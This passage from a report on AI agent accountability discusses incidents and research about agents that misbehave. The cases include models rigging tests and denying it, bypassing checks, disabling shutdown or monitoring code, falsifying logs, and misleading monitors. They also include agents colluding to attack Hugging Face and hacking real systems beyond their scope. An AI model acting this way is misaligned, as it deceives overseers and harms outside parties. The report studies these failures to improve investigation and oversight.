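With no penalties, the model does best by cheating and admitting it. The developer learns about the cheating, but the training still favors it. If admitting it lowers the reward by 0.5, the model does best by cheating and denying it, so the cheating continues and the developer no longer hears about it.

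Under the third scheme, the model does best by trying honestly. Admitting to cheating still carries a penalty, but a much smaller one than a denial that the judge detects. Amnesty and deterrence are therefore compatible to some extent, as long as the developer detects enough of the denials. In this example the judge detects half. If the model learned to fool the judge nine times out of ten, cheating and denying would be worth 1.3 even under the third scheme (0.5 + 0.9 − 0.1), and would again be the best choice.

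Much of the third scheme's deterrence comes from the judge's ability to recognize a false denial without the model's help. A developer that could reliably recognize false denials would have less need for confessions. OpenAI observes that if it knew for certain that a model had broken a rule, it could penalize the violation directly.

A developer might unintentionally undo the amnesty by using confessions to find bad behavior, training the model until the confessions stop, and then releasing it. ML Safety Newsletter warns that this selects for models that behave well and also for models that behave badly and lie about it. OpenAI made the same point about scheming in general, noting that when bad behavior disappears during training, the model may only have become better at hiding it.

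*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) studied a related method, training a model against a lie detector, and found that it can produce either honesty or evasion. Deception fell when the detector caught a high proportion of lies, when the model learned from responses other than its own latest ones, and when a strong penalty kept it from drifting far from its original behavior. Wang and colleagues left open whether their own honesty methods would still work if they were part of a training reward.

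A developer can still act on what a model admits. If many confessions describe rigged tests, the developer can fix the tests so that rigging them no longer works. This removes the gain from cheating without penalizing the admission. An operator can also undo an agent's change to a safeguard, or narrow the agent's permissions for the next job. These responses protect other people whether or not they matter to the agent. But if confessing to misconduct also lowers the agent's reward, the agent has a reason to hide it, and OpenAI's tests did not include that incentive.

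## Checking an explanation against the evidence

The agent writes both its confessions and its reasoning traces, so a reviewer has to compare them with other evidence before relying on them. She can usually check what the agent says it did against logs, files and messages. To check the reasons it gives, she may have to put the agent back in the same situation, change something, and see whether it acts differently.

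### What the record can settle

The coding agent's false denial in October was a claim about its own actions, and software can check many such claims automatically. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must explain each proposed action as a set of specific claims, such as which tool it will use, which records it will touch and where the data will go. A server compares these claims with facts it holds independently. It blocks the action if a claim contradicts those facts, and refers the action to a person if a claim is uncertain or incomplete. The agent can add a prose summary, but the summary can't be grounds for allowing the action.

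An agent might claim to be exporting 50 records to a company folder when its command would send 5,000 to an outside address. The server can catch this without information about the agent's motives. In 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, the system responded as specified every time and allowed none of the 96 serious contradictions. These results show that the system follows its rules, but not that the rules cover everything a real agent might do. The system also depends on the server's own facts being correct.

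Their system makes these comparisons before the agent acts, but a reviewer can also make them afterwards if the logs are intact. The logs will not show why the agent acted. If an agent exported too many records, the log entry would look the same whether it had misread the request, obeyed an instruction hidden in a document or wanted the data for some other purpose.

### Why the motive matters

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers developing these methods, gives the example of a company that catches its model deleting code that monitors the model's actions. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the program faster, the company could probably prevent a repeat with a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them. If the model meant to escape monitoring,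 it would look for a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

The post calls a harmful action a mistake if the AI system did not realize it was causing harm. It calls the action misalignment, or knowing misconduct, if the system knew it was violating the user's intent. American judges can mostly ignore an official's sincerity, but an AI developer has to ask what the system knew, because the right remedy depends on the answer.

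### Changing one thing at a time

An investigator starts by reading traces from several runs and listing possible causes of the misbehavior. Even an unfaithful trace can suggest something to test. For each cause, she predicts what the model would do if some feature of the situation were different. She then changes that feature, runs the model many times with and without the change, and compares how often it misbehaves.

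*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the post, applies this method to six tasks in which models behaved badly. Nobody knows for certain why a model did something, so the researchers looked for separate experiments that pointed to the same cause.

An earlier study by Aditya and Gerson shows how far a model's own account can differ from experimental results. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files showed that its main client was a government agency using the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65 percent of runs, the model added a warning to the email. When asked to justify its actions, it cited many concerns at once, including law, ethics and the investors' interests. Removing the ethical content from the files reduced the rate of warnings to 35 percent. This was about three times the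 effect of any other single change, although ethics was not the reason the model gave most often.

But ethics was not the whole explanation either. The model warned the company's board in 88 percent of runs, but a regulator in only 23 percent and a reporter in 29 percent. If ethics were the only factor, the rates would probably have been more similar. Aditya and Gerson think the recipient's financial stake in the company also mattered.

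Changing one feature at a time can also miss a cause. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate once Aditya and Gerson had removed several stronger influences. An edit may also change more than the investigator intended. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, addresses part of this problem by building tests with 12 features it can vary independently. It runs many combinations and estimates the effect of each feature statistically. Only six of the 12 features would matter to an agent pursuing goals such as self-preservation.

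### A model that avoided tedious work

In one case from *Model Incrimination*, researchers asked a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to add an automatic check for type errors to a software library and then save a new file to the project's history. The library already contained many type errors, so the check blocked the save. The model could either fix them all, which was tedious, or bypass the check, which violated its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13 percent of runs.

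The model's traces often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. They also included arguments that its own approach was more proper than the user's. If the model had given a reviewer only the second reason, the reviewer might have thought the model and the user had an honest disagreement about good practice.

The researchers first tested whether the model was avoiding effort. If so, it should evade the fixes less often when there were fewer errors to fix. As they reduced the number of errors, the evasion rate fell steadily.

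The model might instead have misunderstood the job as leaving the errors alone. If so, some of its answers should have shown this when it was asked about the situation in the third person, as though somebody else were doing the job, but none did.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They predicted that a model that knew this would try to hide its evasion, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would reveal the evasion. The model chose the narrow review no more often after evading the fixes than after doing the job properly.

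The researchers concluded that the model was avoiding effort, but found no substantial evidence that it had knowingly misbehaved. They warned that they could easily be wrong about the second point. The model may have suspected a test, or not understood what the choice of review meant. Like many people, it may also have been willing to cut a corner but not to cover it up.

A negative result is weak evidence if the test misses most cover-ups. Suppose, for illustration, that the investigator initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the model knew the user would disapprove. If this test would expose only 30 percent of models that knew, finding no cover-up lowers her estimate to about 41 percent (0.35/0.85). If the test would expose 90 percent of them, her estimate falls to about 9 percent (0.05/0.55). She can find out how good the test is by trying it on a model she knows is hiding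 something.

### Alarming behavior with innocent causes

The post lists ten cases in which models' behavior looked sinister until somebody investigated. In one, which looked like self-preservation, models working through math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions not to. The models were confused about whether finishing the problems took priority over allowing the shutdown, and they stopped interfering when the researchers told them that the shutdown instruction came first.

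In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted false and damaging material about Anthropic in the real ones. Anthropic found that the model had taken the planted text for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, and that it had been trained to ignore such attacks. The user still received false results. But although the model had seemed to be lying to protect its developer, training it to be less loyal would not have addressed the cause.

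A third case is relevant to whether a duty to explain can change behavior. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to write instructions that would make an older model better at math in general. The model often copied the answers to the practice problems into the instructions. It stopped when the software made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post attributes the original behavior to poor judgment rather than deliberate cheating.

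This result gives some support to the hope that having to account for its actions will make an agent act better. But the software questioned the model during the work and named the exact fault, which a reviewer asking afterwards cannot do. The result also doesn't rule out deliberate cheating, since a model that knew it was cheating might also stop once it saw that someone was checking.

A commenter on *Why did my model do that*, a forum post on these methods, expects that reasoning models will increasingly get away with seeming confused. The commenter wants investigators to be as cautious about calling a model confused as about calling it misaligned.

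### A belief that did not explain the action

Anthropic had to withdraw an innocent explanation of its models' behavior. In four incidents, Claude models gained access to outside organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Their instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. In July 2026, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated in their traces. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

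In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that outside computers then installed. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time and without the earlier reasoning. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1 percent of the time.

Anthropic also reran the model from just before it committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model now wrote that its target might be real in 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent of runs, about as often as before. If the model had acted mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behavior more. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that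 it was dealing with the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of runs.

The model also seemed to continue partly because it had already started. Reminding it which systems were in scope stopped it 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time when the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

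Claude Mythos 5 doesn't fit neatly into either category. It didn't clearly know that it was harming real people, but it also made no honest effort to find out. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness, and counts both as misalignment. Claude Opus 4.7 came closer to an ordinary mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it was much less likely to continue.

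In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognizing a real company's name. Reruns partly supported recognition as the explanation, because the model never stopped when Anthropic substituted an invented name. But with the real name, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. The name did influence the model, but a reviewer who relied on the explanation would have greatly overestimated how often recognizing a real company would make the model stop.

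### The Hugging Face investigation

The largest public attempt to find out why agents misbehaved concerned the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, report what they learned at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and used it largely to work out how to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

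The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate about the period from June 26 to July 13: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they cooperated with each other, and whether the test contributed to their behavior. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behavior, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

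The investigators spent six days on site over three visits and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. By the end they had about 1,300, including those of most agents that had used the main message board. The extra visits also allowed them to correct some basic misunderstandings. Until the third visit, for example, they thought a word that appeared throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the agents' work.

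To study motives, AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour and tagged each transcript with every reason the agent had expressed. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The analysts judged that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. Earlier accounts differed, describing the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions.

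The agents were so interested in the scorer because they believed it would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the permitted way. OpenAI had not included such a check, but because the agents expected one, many looked for ways to make improper work look proper. The expectation of review gave them a reason to falsify the evidence, whereas people who expect to justify a judgment sometimes think more carefully.

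Many agents also knew the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent has no obvious reason to invent an admission like this, so it is better evidence than an excuse. Only three to six agents in the transcripts the investigators searched considered alerting a human, and none did.

The investigators could not test these conclusions by rerunning or questioning the main model, an internal research model whose copies made up about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. So the investigators could not find out whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if their tasks had been solvable, or if they had known that nobody would read their transcripts. The counts of motives are counts of stated reasons, which were also the starting point of the Kimi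 investigation. The investigators also had no time to check the tags carefully.

### AI analysts and falsified records

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI provided free computing credits for this, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript.

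Wijk and colleagues found that these analysts often uncritically adopted the view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The analysts' summaries may therefore be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, or may exaggerate how impressive the agents' work was. Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst, because about 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on it. The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

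Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested new monitors that read traces. The monitors missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them that everything was simulated. In both cases, the AI reviewer accepted the agent's view of the situation instead of checking it. The experiment with separate copies of Mythos 5 suggests a partial remedy. The copies judged the evidence more accurately when they had not seen the earlier reasoning, so an AI reviewer could assess an agent's actions and their results before reading the agent's reasons.

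The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. About 7 percent contained records that the agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler falsification. They found no case of an agent successfully changing older entries.

Log tampering is a serious problem for quick checks as well as for the study of motives. If an agent can alter the log, a reviewer who compares its explanation with the log may only be comparing two things the agent wrote.

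The investigators could check how complete their transcripts were because they also had a separate copy of the agents' messages. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had sent each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant message activity, although many individual transcripts had gaps. Such a cross-check works best when the agent cannot access both records.

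### What a rerun requires

To rerun an incident, an investigator needs at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. These may not be enough if the agent used outside services, because a website or database may have changed since. Another language model can simulate the services' replies, though the simulation may give the agent clues it did not have originally. The Hugging Face case shows that the developer must also keep the model itself available.

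An operator cannot clear an agent just because it behaves well when given the job again, since models do not always act the same way. Kimi K2 Thinking evaded its tedious fixes in 13 percent of runs, so an investigator who reran that task ten times would have about a one in four chance of never seeing it happen (0.87^10).

The investigator also needs a readable trace to work out what to test. The post argues that even a monitor that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a model would not be enough, because somebody would still have to think of the right question. Few people would have asked whether Claude Opus 4.5 had mistaken damaging search results for an attack. If traces keep getting shorter, investigators will need another source of hypotheses.

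These checks take a lot of work, so an operator can run them on only a few incidents. The post recommends them for the most suspicious cases that routine monitoring flags, and warns that too many false alarms would make them unworkable.

### Independent investigations

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

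METR wants these investigations to establish what happened, what drove the agent, and what the root cause was. For example, investigators would check whether particular training runs rewarded the behavior and whether the developer's remedy would remove the cause. Outside researchers would need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behavior changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

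The six days at OpenAI were an investigation of the narrower kind. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledge in a note to the report that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

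A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and suggested that legislators consider requiring both for serious incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also draws on aviation, where formal reporting systems cover near misses as well as accidents. These reports let investigators look for patterns across many cases, which the Hugging Face investigation did not attempt.

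Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are closer to what METR proposed.

Anthropic has also looked for the origin of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning in the model's training data. It found examples in training transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks did not seem to encourage the behavior directly. Adding more alignment training reduced it, which may help explain why newer models show less of it. Even with full access to the model and its training, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

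## Who answers for an AI agent, and what follows a bad explanation

When an official loses in court, the case goes back to her agency, which writes new reasons and decides again, perhaps with different staff. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes what European lawyers call the "principle of motivation". A public body must connect its decision to the law and the facts so that the citizen can contest it, and the body is responsible if the reasoning is bad.

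An AI agent cannot pay compensation or defend itself in court, so someone else has to answer for the explanations it writes. This is usually the company that runs the agent (the operator) or the one that trained its model (the developer). The table compares the duty in the two settings.

| Part of the duty | When an agency decides | When an AI agent acts | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the reasons | The agency, whoever drafted them | The operator or developer, even if the agent writes the text | Yes |
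| To whom | The person affected and the court | Usually the operator's own staff, sometimes a user, a regulator or an outsider whom the act harmed | Partly, because many acts affect no identifiable person |
| When the reasons become fixed | When the agency decides | Only if the operator stores the trace or demands reasons before the act | Not automatically |
| What record supports them | The material the agency had when it decided | Logs, files, messages and the trace | Yes, if the agent cannot alter them |
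| Who reviews | An independent court | Employees, another model or, occasionally, invited outsiders | Mostly not |
| What follows a bad explanation | A fuller explanation, a new decision or cancellation | Reversal of the act, retraining, fewer permissions, shutdown or a penalty for the company | Partly |

The record carries over best. An agent's log can hold every command it ran, which is much more than most officials leave behind.

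An operator could copy the *Chenery* rule by rejecting any reason that does not appear in the trace or log from the time of the act. Only half of the argument for that rule would apply, because the Supreme Court was partly protecting Congress's choice of who decides, and a company has no such division of power between itself and its agent. If its engineers find a good reason for a change that the agent made for a bad one, they can keep the change. But they still need the agent's original reason to know whether to trust its next change.

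The most obvious gap is the lack of independent review. A court has no stake in a government agency's work, but the person reviewing an AI agent often works for the company that built it. An applicant who is refused a license knows about the refusal and can sue, whereas few people outside OpenAI could have known that its agent had dropped a safeguard in October until the company disclosed it.

### Explanation rights in Europe

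European law already gives people rights to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and the organization that uses the software must provide it. The oldest of these rights is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit too poor.

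The Court held that the firm behind the assessment had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer could understand how it had used her data. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how much different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. A firm that claims trade secrets must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation, and the customer could test what the firm told her about the effect of different data.

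A separate right for borrowers took effect on 20 November 2026, under a revised directive on consumer credit. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a consumer can ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment, human involvement and a review of the decision. This right applies if the assessment involves any automated processing, while the GDPR right applies only if the decision is based solely on automated processing.

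Article 86 of the AI Act binds the deployer, the organization using a high-risk AI system. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in hiring, education and policing. Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems on that list. It also does not apply where other EU law provides the same right, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) concludes that this exception covers consumer credit scoring.

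The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change the wording of Article 86, but they made its timing confusing. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026. The amendments kept that date but postponed the rules for classifying the listed systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows. The right therefore seems to be in force while the classification it depends on is not, and it is unclear what anyone could claim before the end of 2027.

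Some systems may remain exempt from the Act for longer. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will cover operators of high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of civil-society groups, warns that the exemption gives companies a reason to release systems before the December 2027 deadline.

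Enforcement is another weakness. Anyone may complain about a breach of the Act, but Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) point out in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* that the authorities do not have to respond or investigate.

The United States has no general right of this kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit and that a Colorado law requiring explanations of consequential decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027.

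Legislators wrote these rights for people whom a system has refused or ranked. The rights would have done little about the October incident, which involved no decision about any particular person.

### Whether existing standards are enough

Legal scholars have mostly asked the narrower question of whether a public agency that uses AI can meet its existing duties. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, think it can, by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, adds that responsible automation might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than current practice does.

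Their argument is good for software that scores every benefits claim by the same method. The agency can publish and defend the method once, and every claimant then knows what the agency applied to her claim. She could not know that if several hundred claims officers were making the decisions. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose agent. Its purpose is to do what people ask, and knowing that does not explain why one copy dropped a safeguard when others on similar jobs kept theirs.

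*Reasoned A(I)dministration* is more cautious about European law, finding the duty to give reasons a useful starting point for AI-informed decisions but unclear in several respects. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, would keep the American standard but have courts apply it more strictly when Congress has left the agency broad discretion, when the AI does substantive work such as drafting a rule, or when the subject affects people's rights or safety. An agency that uses AI to find documents would face less scrutiny than one that uses it to write a policy on sheltering pregnant teenage migrants.

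A company could sort its agents' actions in much the same way and save its reviewers' time for the serious ones. In the October case, though, the job was routine and became a safety matter only because of how the agent interpreted its instructions. The company would therefore have to sort actions by what the agent did rather than by what it was asked to do.

In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Ping asks for more than Coglianese and Lehr do. Ping says a government AI tool should use the evidence accurately, explain its result in enough detail for someone to reproduce it, and describe the process it actually followed. Ping doubts that asking a model to reason step by step achieves this. Models sometimes start well and change course at the last moment. Writing out the steps makes them invent fewer facts, but it can make the remaining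 inventions harder to spot, and people tend to trust a machine that shows its work.

Ping bases the demand for a true account on *Chenery*, but courts applying that rule do not ask whether an agency's stated reasons were its actual ones. Ping therefore asks more of software than courts ask of officials. The stricter standard still makes sense for AI agents, which face few of the pressures that discourage officials from lying.

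Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that explanations composed afterwards only approximate what a complex model did, so they are too unreliable to show that a decision was unfair or to justify overturning it. Douglas would allow full automation only with models simple enough to trace, such as a decision tree that checks income and then credit history. This standard would rule out full automation by any agent built on a language model.

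Nobody can trace how a human brain reaches a decision either, and some scholars infer that the law should not require this of machines. Slosser and Olsen (2025) call this the universal inscrutability argument in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*. They quote an objection by Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who say that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, the considerations that the decision-maker actually took into account. We can ask a person for these reasons and scrutinize the answer without knowing anything about brain chemistry, but if a machine has no motives, it has no such reasons to give.

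Slosser and Olsen reply that the law requires the institution to give reasons that justify its decision, not the private motives of the official who made it. A decision may have an arbitrary cause and still have a sound legal ground. If software can supply equally good grounds, they see no reason to care that those grounds motivated no one, and they suggest judging explanations by something like a Turing test.

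Slosser and Olsen's standard is closer than Ping's to what courts do. It may well be enough for a benefits claimant, who needs a lawful decision and a ground she can dispute. It would be a poor way to judge an agent that removed a safeguard, because the company has to predict what the agent will do next time. Slosser and Olsen recognize the danger of persuasive but false explanations, and rely on robust institutions to guard against it.

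Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, is more concerned about the officials than about the machines. Nevada planned to have a Google AI service draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would check each draft, then sign or revise it. But the duty to give reasons is meant to make somebody think about the claimant's arguments, and a referee who receives a finished justification may never have to.

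In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had relied on a summary of people's objections to a development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. The court held that he had to consider the objections himself. Pasquale wants courts to revive such duties, except in simple, minor matters such as a ticket for running a red light.

Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale quotes, offers the best defense of rubber-stamping. He argues that it can be a sensible way for overworked officials to reach decent decisions at a bearable cost, and that auditing their thoughtfulness would be expensive and hard to define. A claimant who cannot pay her rent may also prefer a quick ruling to a thoughtful one. But a referee who spends five minutes on each ruling could sign 96 in an eight-hour day, compared with perhaps two or three before, and she would be unlikely to catch many subtle errors.

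A manager who signs an agent's explanation of its own mistake is in the referee's position. The company could instead require her to explain why she gave the agent its permissions and how she checked its account. The agent could draft that answer too, but she has colleagues, a reputation and a job to lose, so the pressures that make the duty to explain effective for officials would at least apply to her.

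### When nobody can send the decision back

A remand is useful only if the agency can still do something different. When the Supreme Court ruled on Overton Park, the highway through the park was still unbuilt, so a new decision could still protect the park. If an AI agent has already emailed customer records to a stranger, reconsidering that decision cannot undo the disclosure.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a bad act does harm H, a reviewer detects it with probability d, and the operator can then undo a share r of the harm. Leaving aside any deterrence, the expected harm that remains is

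H × (1 − d × r).

Suppose an agent's harmful acts cause 100 units of harm. If the operator can undo 80 percent of the harm from the acts it detects, raising the detection rate from 50 to 90 percent lowers the remaining harm from 60 to 28. If it can undo only 10 percent, the same improvement lowers the remaining harm from 95 to 91. Better explanations do little for the victims of an act that nobody can reverse, though they can help prevent the next one. For such acts, an operator would do better to require approval first or to make them reversible, for instance by holding outgoing transfers for an hour or keeping deleted files for a month.

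Legal rules can also make a decision irreversible. Pasquale cites a warning about the Nevada plan that a court may not substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If the referee signs a draft containing a factual error, the claimant may have no way to correct it.

Retiring or retraining a model after an incident causes a different problem, because the version that acted may no longer exist. An agency outlasts its officials, so Secretary Nielsen could at least be asked to explain her predecessor's decision on DACA. A retrained model can read the old version's transcript and suggest a reason, but largely as an outsider, and rerunning it shows only whether the repair worked. A developer therefore needs to save the old version before making any changes.

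The old version's reasons also don't constrain a new model unless the operator keeps them on file and either gives them to the model or checks its decisions against them. The town official in the earlier example, by contrast, was bound in later decisions by her reason for refusing the bar. Software could track past reasons and check new decisions against them more thoroughly than most town halls do, but someone has to set it up.

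Many copies of an agent can make the same mistake before anyone reviews the first case. Suppose 10,000 copies do maintenance jobs overnight and 2 percent of them drop a safeguard, leaving 200 systems weakened by morning. A reviewer who reads 50 explanations chosen at random has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98^50) of seeing at least one from those 200 copies, and she must then recognize the problem.

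Copies of an AI agent may act for different reasons. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one model, yet they expressed different motives, so one copy cannot answer for the rest. Shutting down the copy that gave a bad explanation achieves almost nothing, because the operator can start an identical one in seconds.

Having many copies of an agent helps the reviewer in one respect. Once she finds the fault, she can search every log for it and send a corrected instruction to all the copies at once. When a court corrects one immigration judge, the correction reaches the others only if they read the ruling.

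When there are many jobs, an operator can also check the agents' results without relying on their explanations. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* proposes that agencies reserve a random set of cases for people to decide by hand, then compare the results with the machine's. An operator could do the same with a few hundred of the maintenance jobs. If people almost never touched the safeguards and the agents did so in one job out of fifty, the difference would be evidence of a fault, even if each agent explained itself well. This works only for jobs that people can still do competently and in reasonable time.

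### Penalizing the agent or the company

The deterrence model at the start of the report works only if the penalty matters to whoever is choosing. An operator can do three main things to an agent after a bad explanation, and only some of them depend on the agent caring about the penalty.

Taking away an AI agent's permissions works regardless of what the agent wants. For example, an agent that can no longer edit monitoring code cannot weaken it. The operator gets less work out of the restricted agent, so this measure also makes the operator think about which permissions are worth granting.

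Retraining is the closest thing to an official learning from a remand, because it can change how later versions of an agent behave. But penalizing the false explanations that a reviewer catches may teach the agent to evade detection rather than to be honest, as training against a lie detector can.

Shutting down an agent protects people from it, provided that every copy is shut down. Threatening an agent with shutdown is much less attractive. The threat can deter only an agent that prefers to keep running, and developers are trying not to build agents that strongly prefer to. Such an agent would also have more reason to conceal what it did.

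Companies respond to penalties in more familiar ways. Deeks (2019) predicts that if judges demand explainable AI from agencies, the heads of those agencies will insist on using it before anyone sues. The judges would be reviewing decisions made with the help of software, and their demands would change the behavior of the people who buy and supervise it. Liability for an agent's acts should work similarly, giving operators reasons to limit permissions and keep complete logs, and developers reasons to test explanations before release.

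The amended AI Act includes a fine for companies that give bad explanations. It also gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, new powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from its corporate group. These systems would normally include a coding agent that a leading developer builds on its own model and offers in Europe. The AI Office can order the company to give access to the system, explain it, and preserve data and documents, though the text leaves unclear whether these include the model itself.

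A company may decline to answer a simple request from the AI Office, but if it does answer, it can be fined for incorrect or misleading information. If the AI Office issues a formal decision requiring an answer, the company can also be fined for incomplete information. To get correct explanations during an inspection, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year.

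The provision on misleading information has no exception for AI-written text, so a company has good reason to check its agent's account against the logs before passing it on. But the AI Office can use these powers only to enforce the Act, and it has no general authority to ask why an agent did something strange.

Penalizing a company whenever it finds and reports misconduct by its agents also gives it a reason not to look. As with a model's confessions, a truthful report must carry a clearly smaller penalty than a false one.

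Liability is hard to divide between an agent's developer and its operator. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier observe that so many parties contribute to an AI system that it is hard to tell who is responsible. Suppose a small firm rents an agent, and the agent deletes a supplier's database. The firm chose the permissions and has the log of commands. The developer has the model, its training data and perhaps the only full copy of the trace. Neither can properly explain the deletion without the other, and each has an incentive to blame the part it did not control.

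The amended Act deals with some of this in advance. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its model or tools must agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will give. For systems on the Annex III list, that duty starts in December 2027. The agreement is meant to help the provider comply with the Act, so the supplier whose database disappeared would not necessarily see that information.
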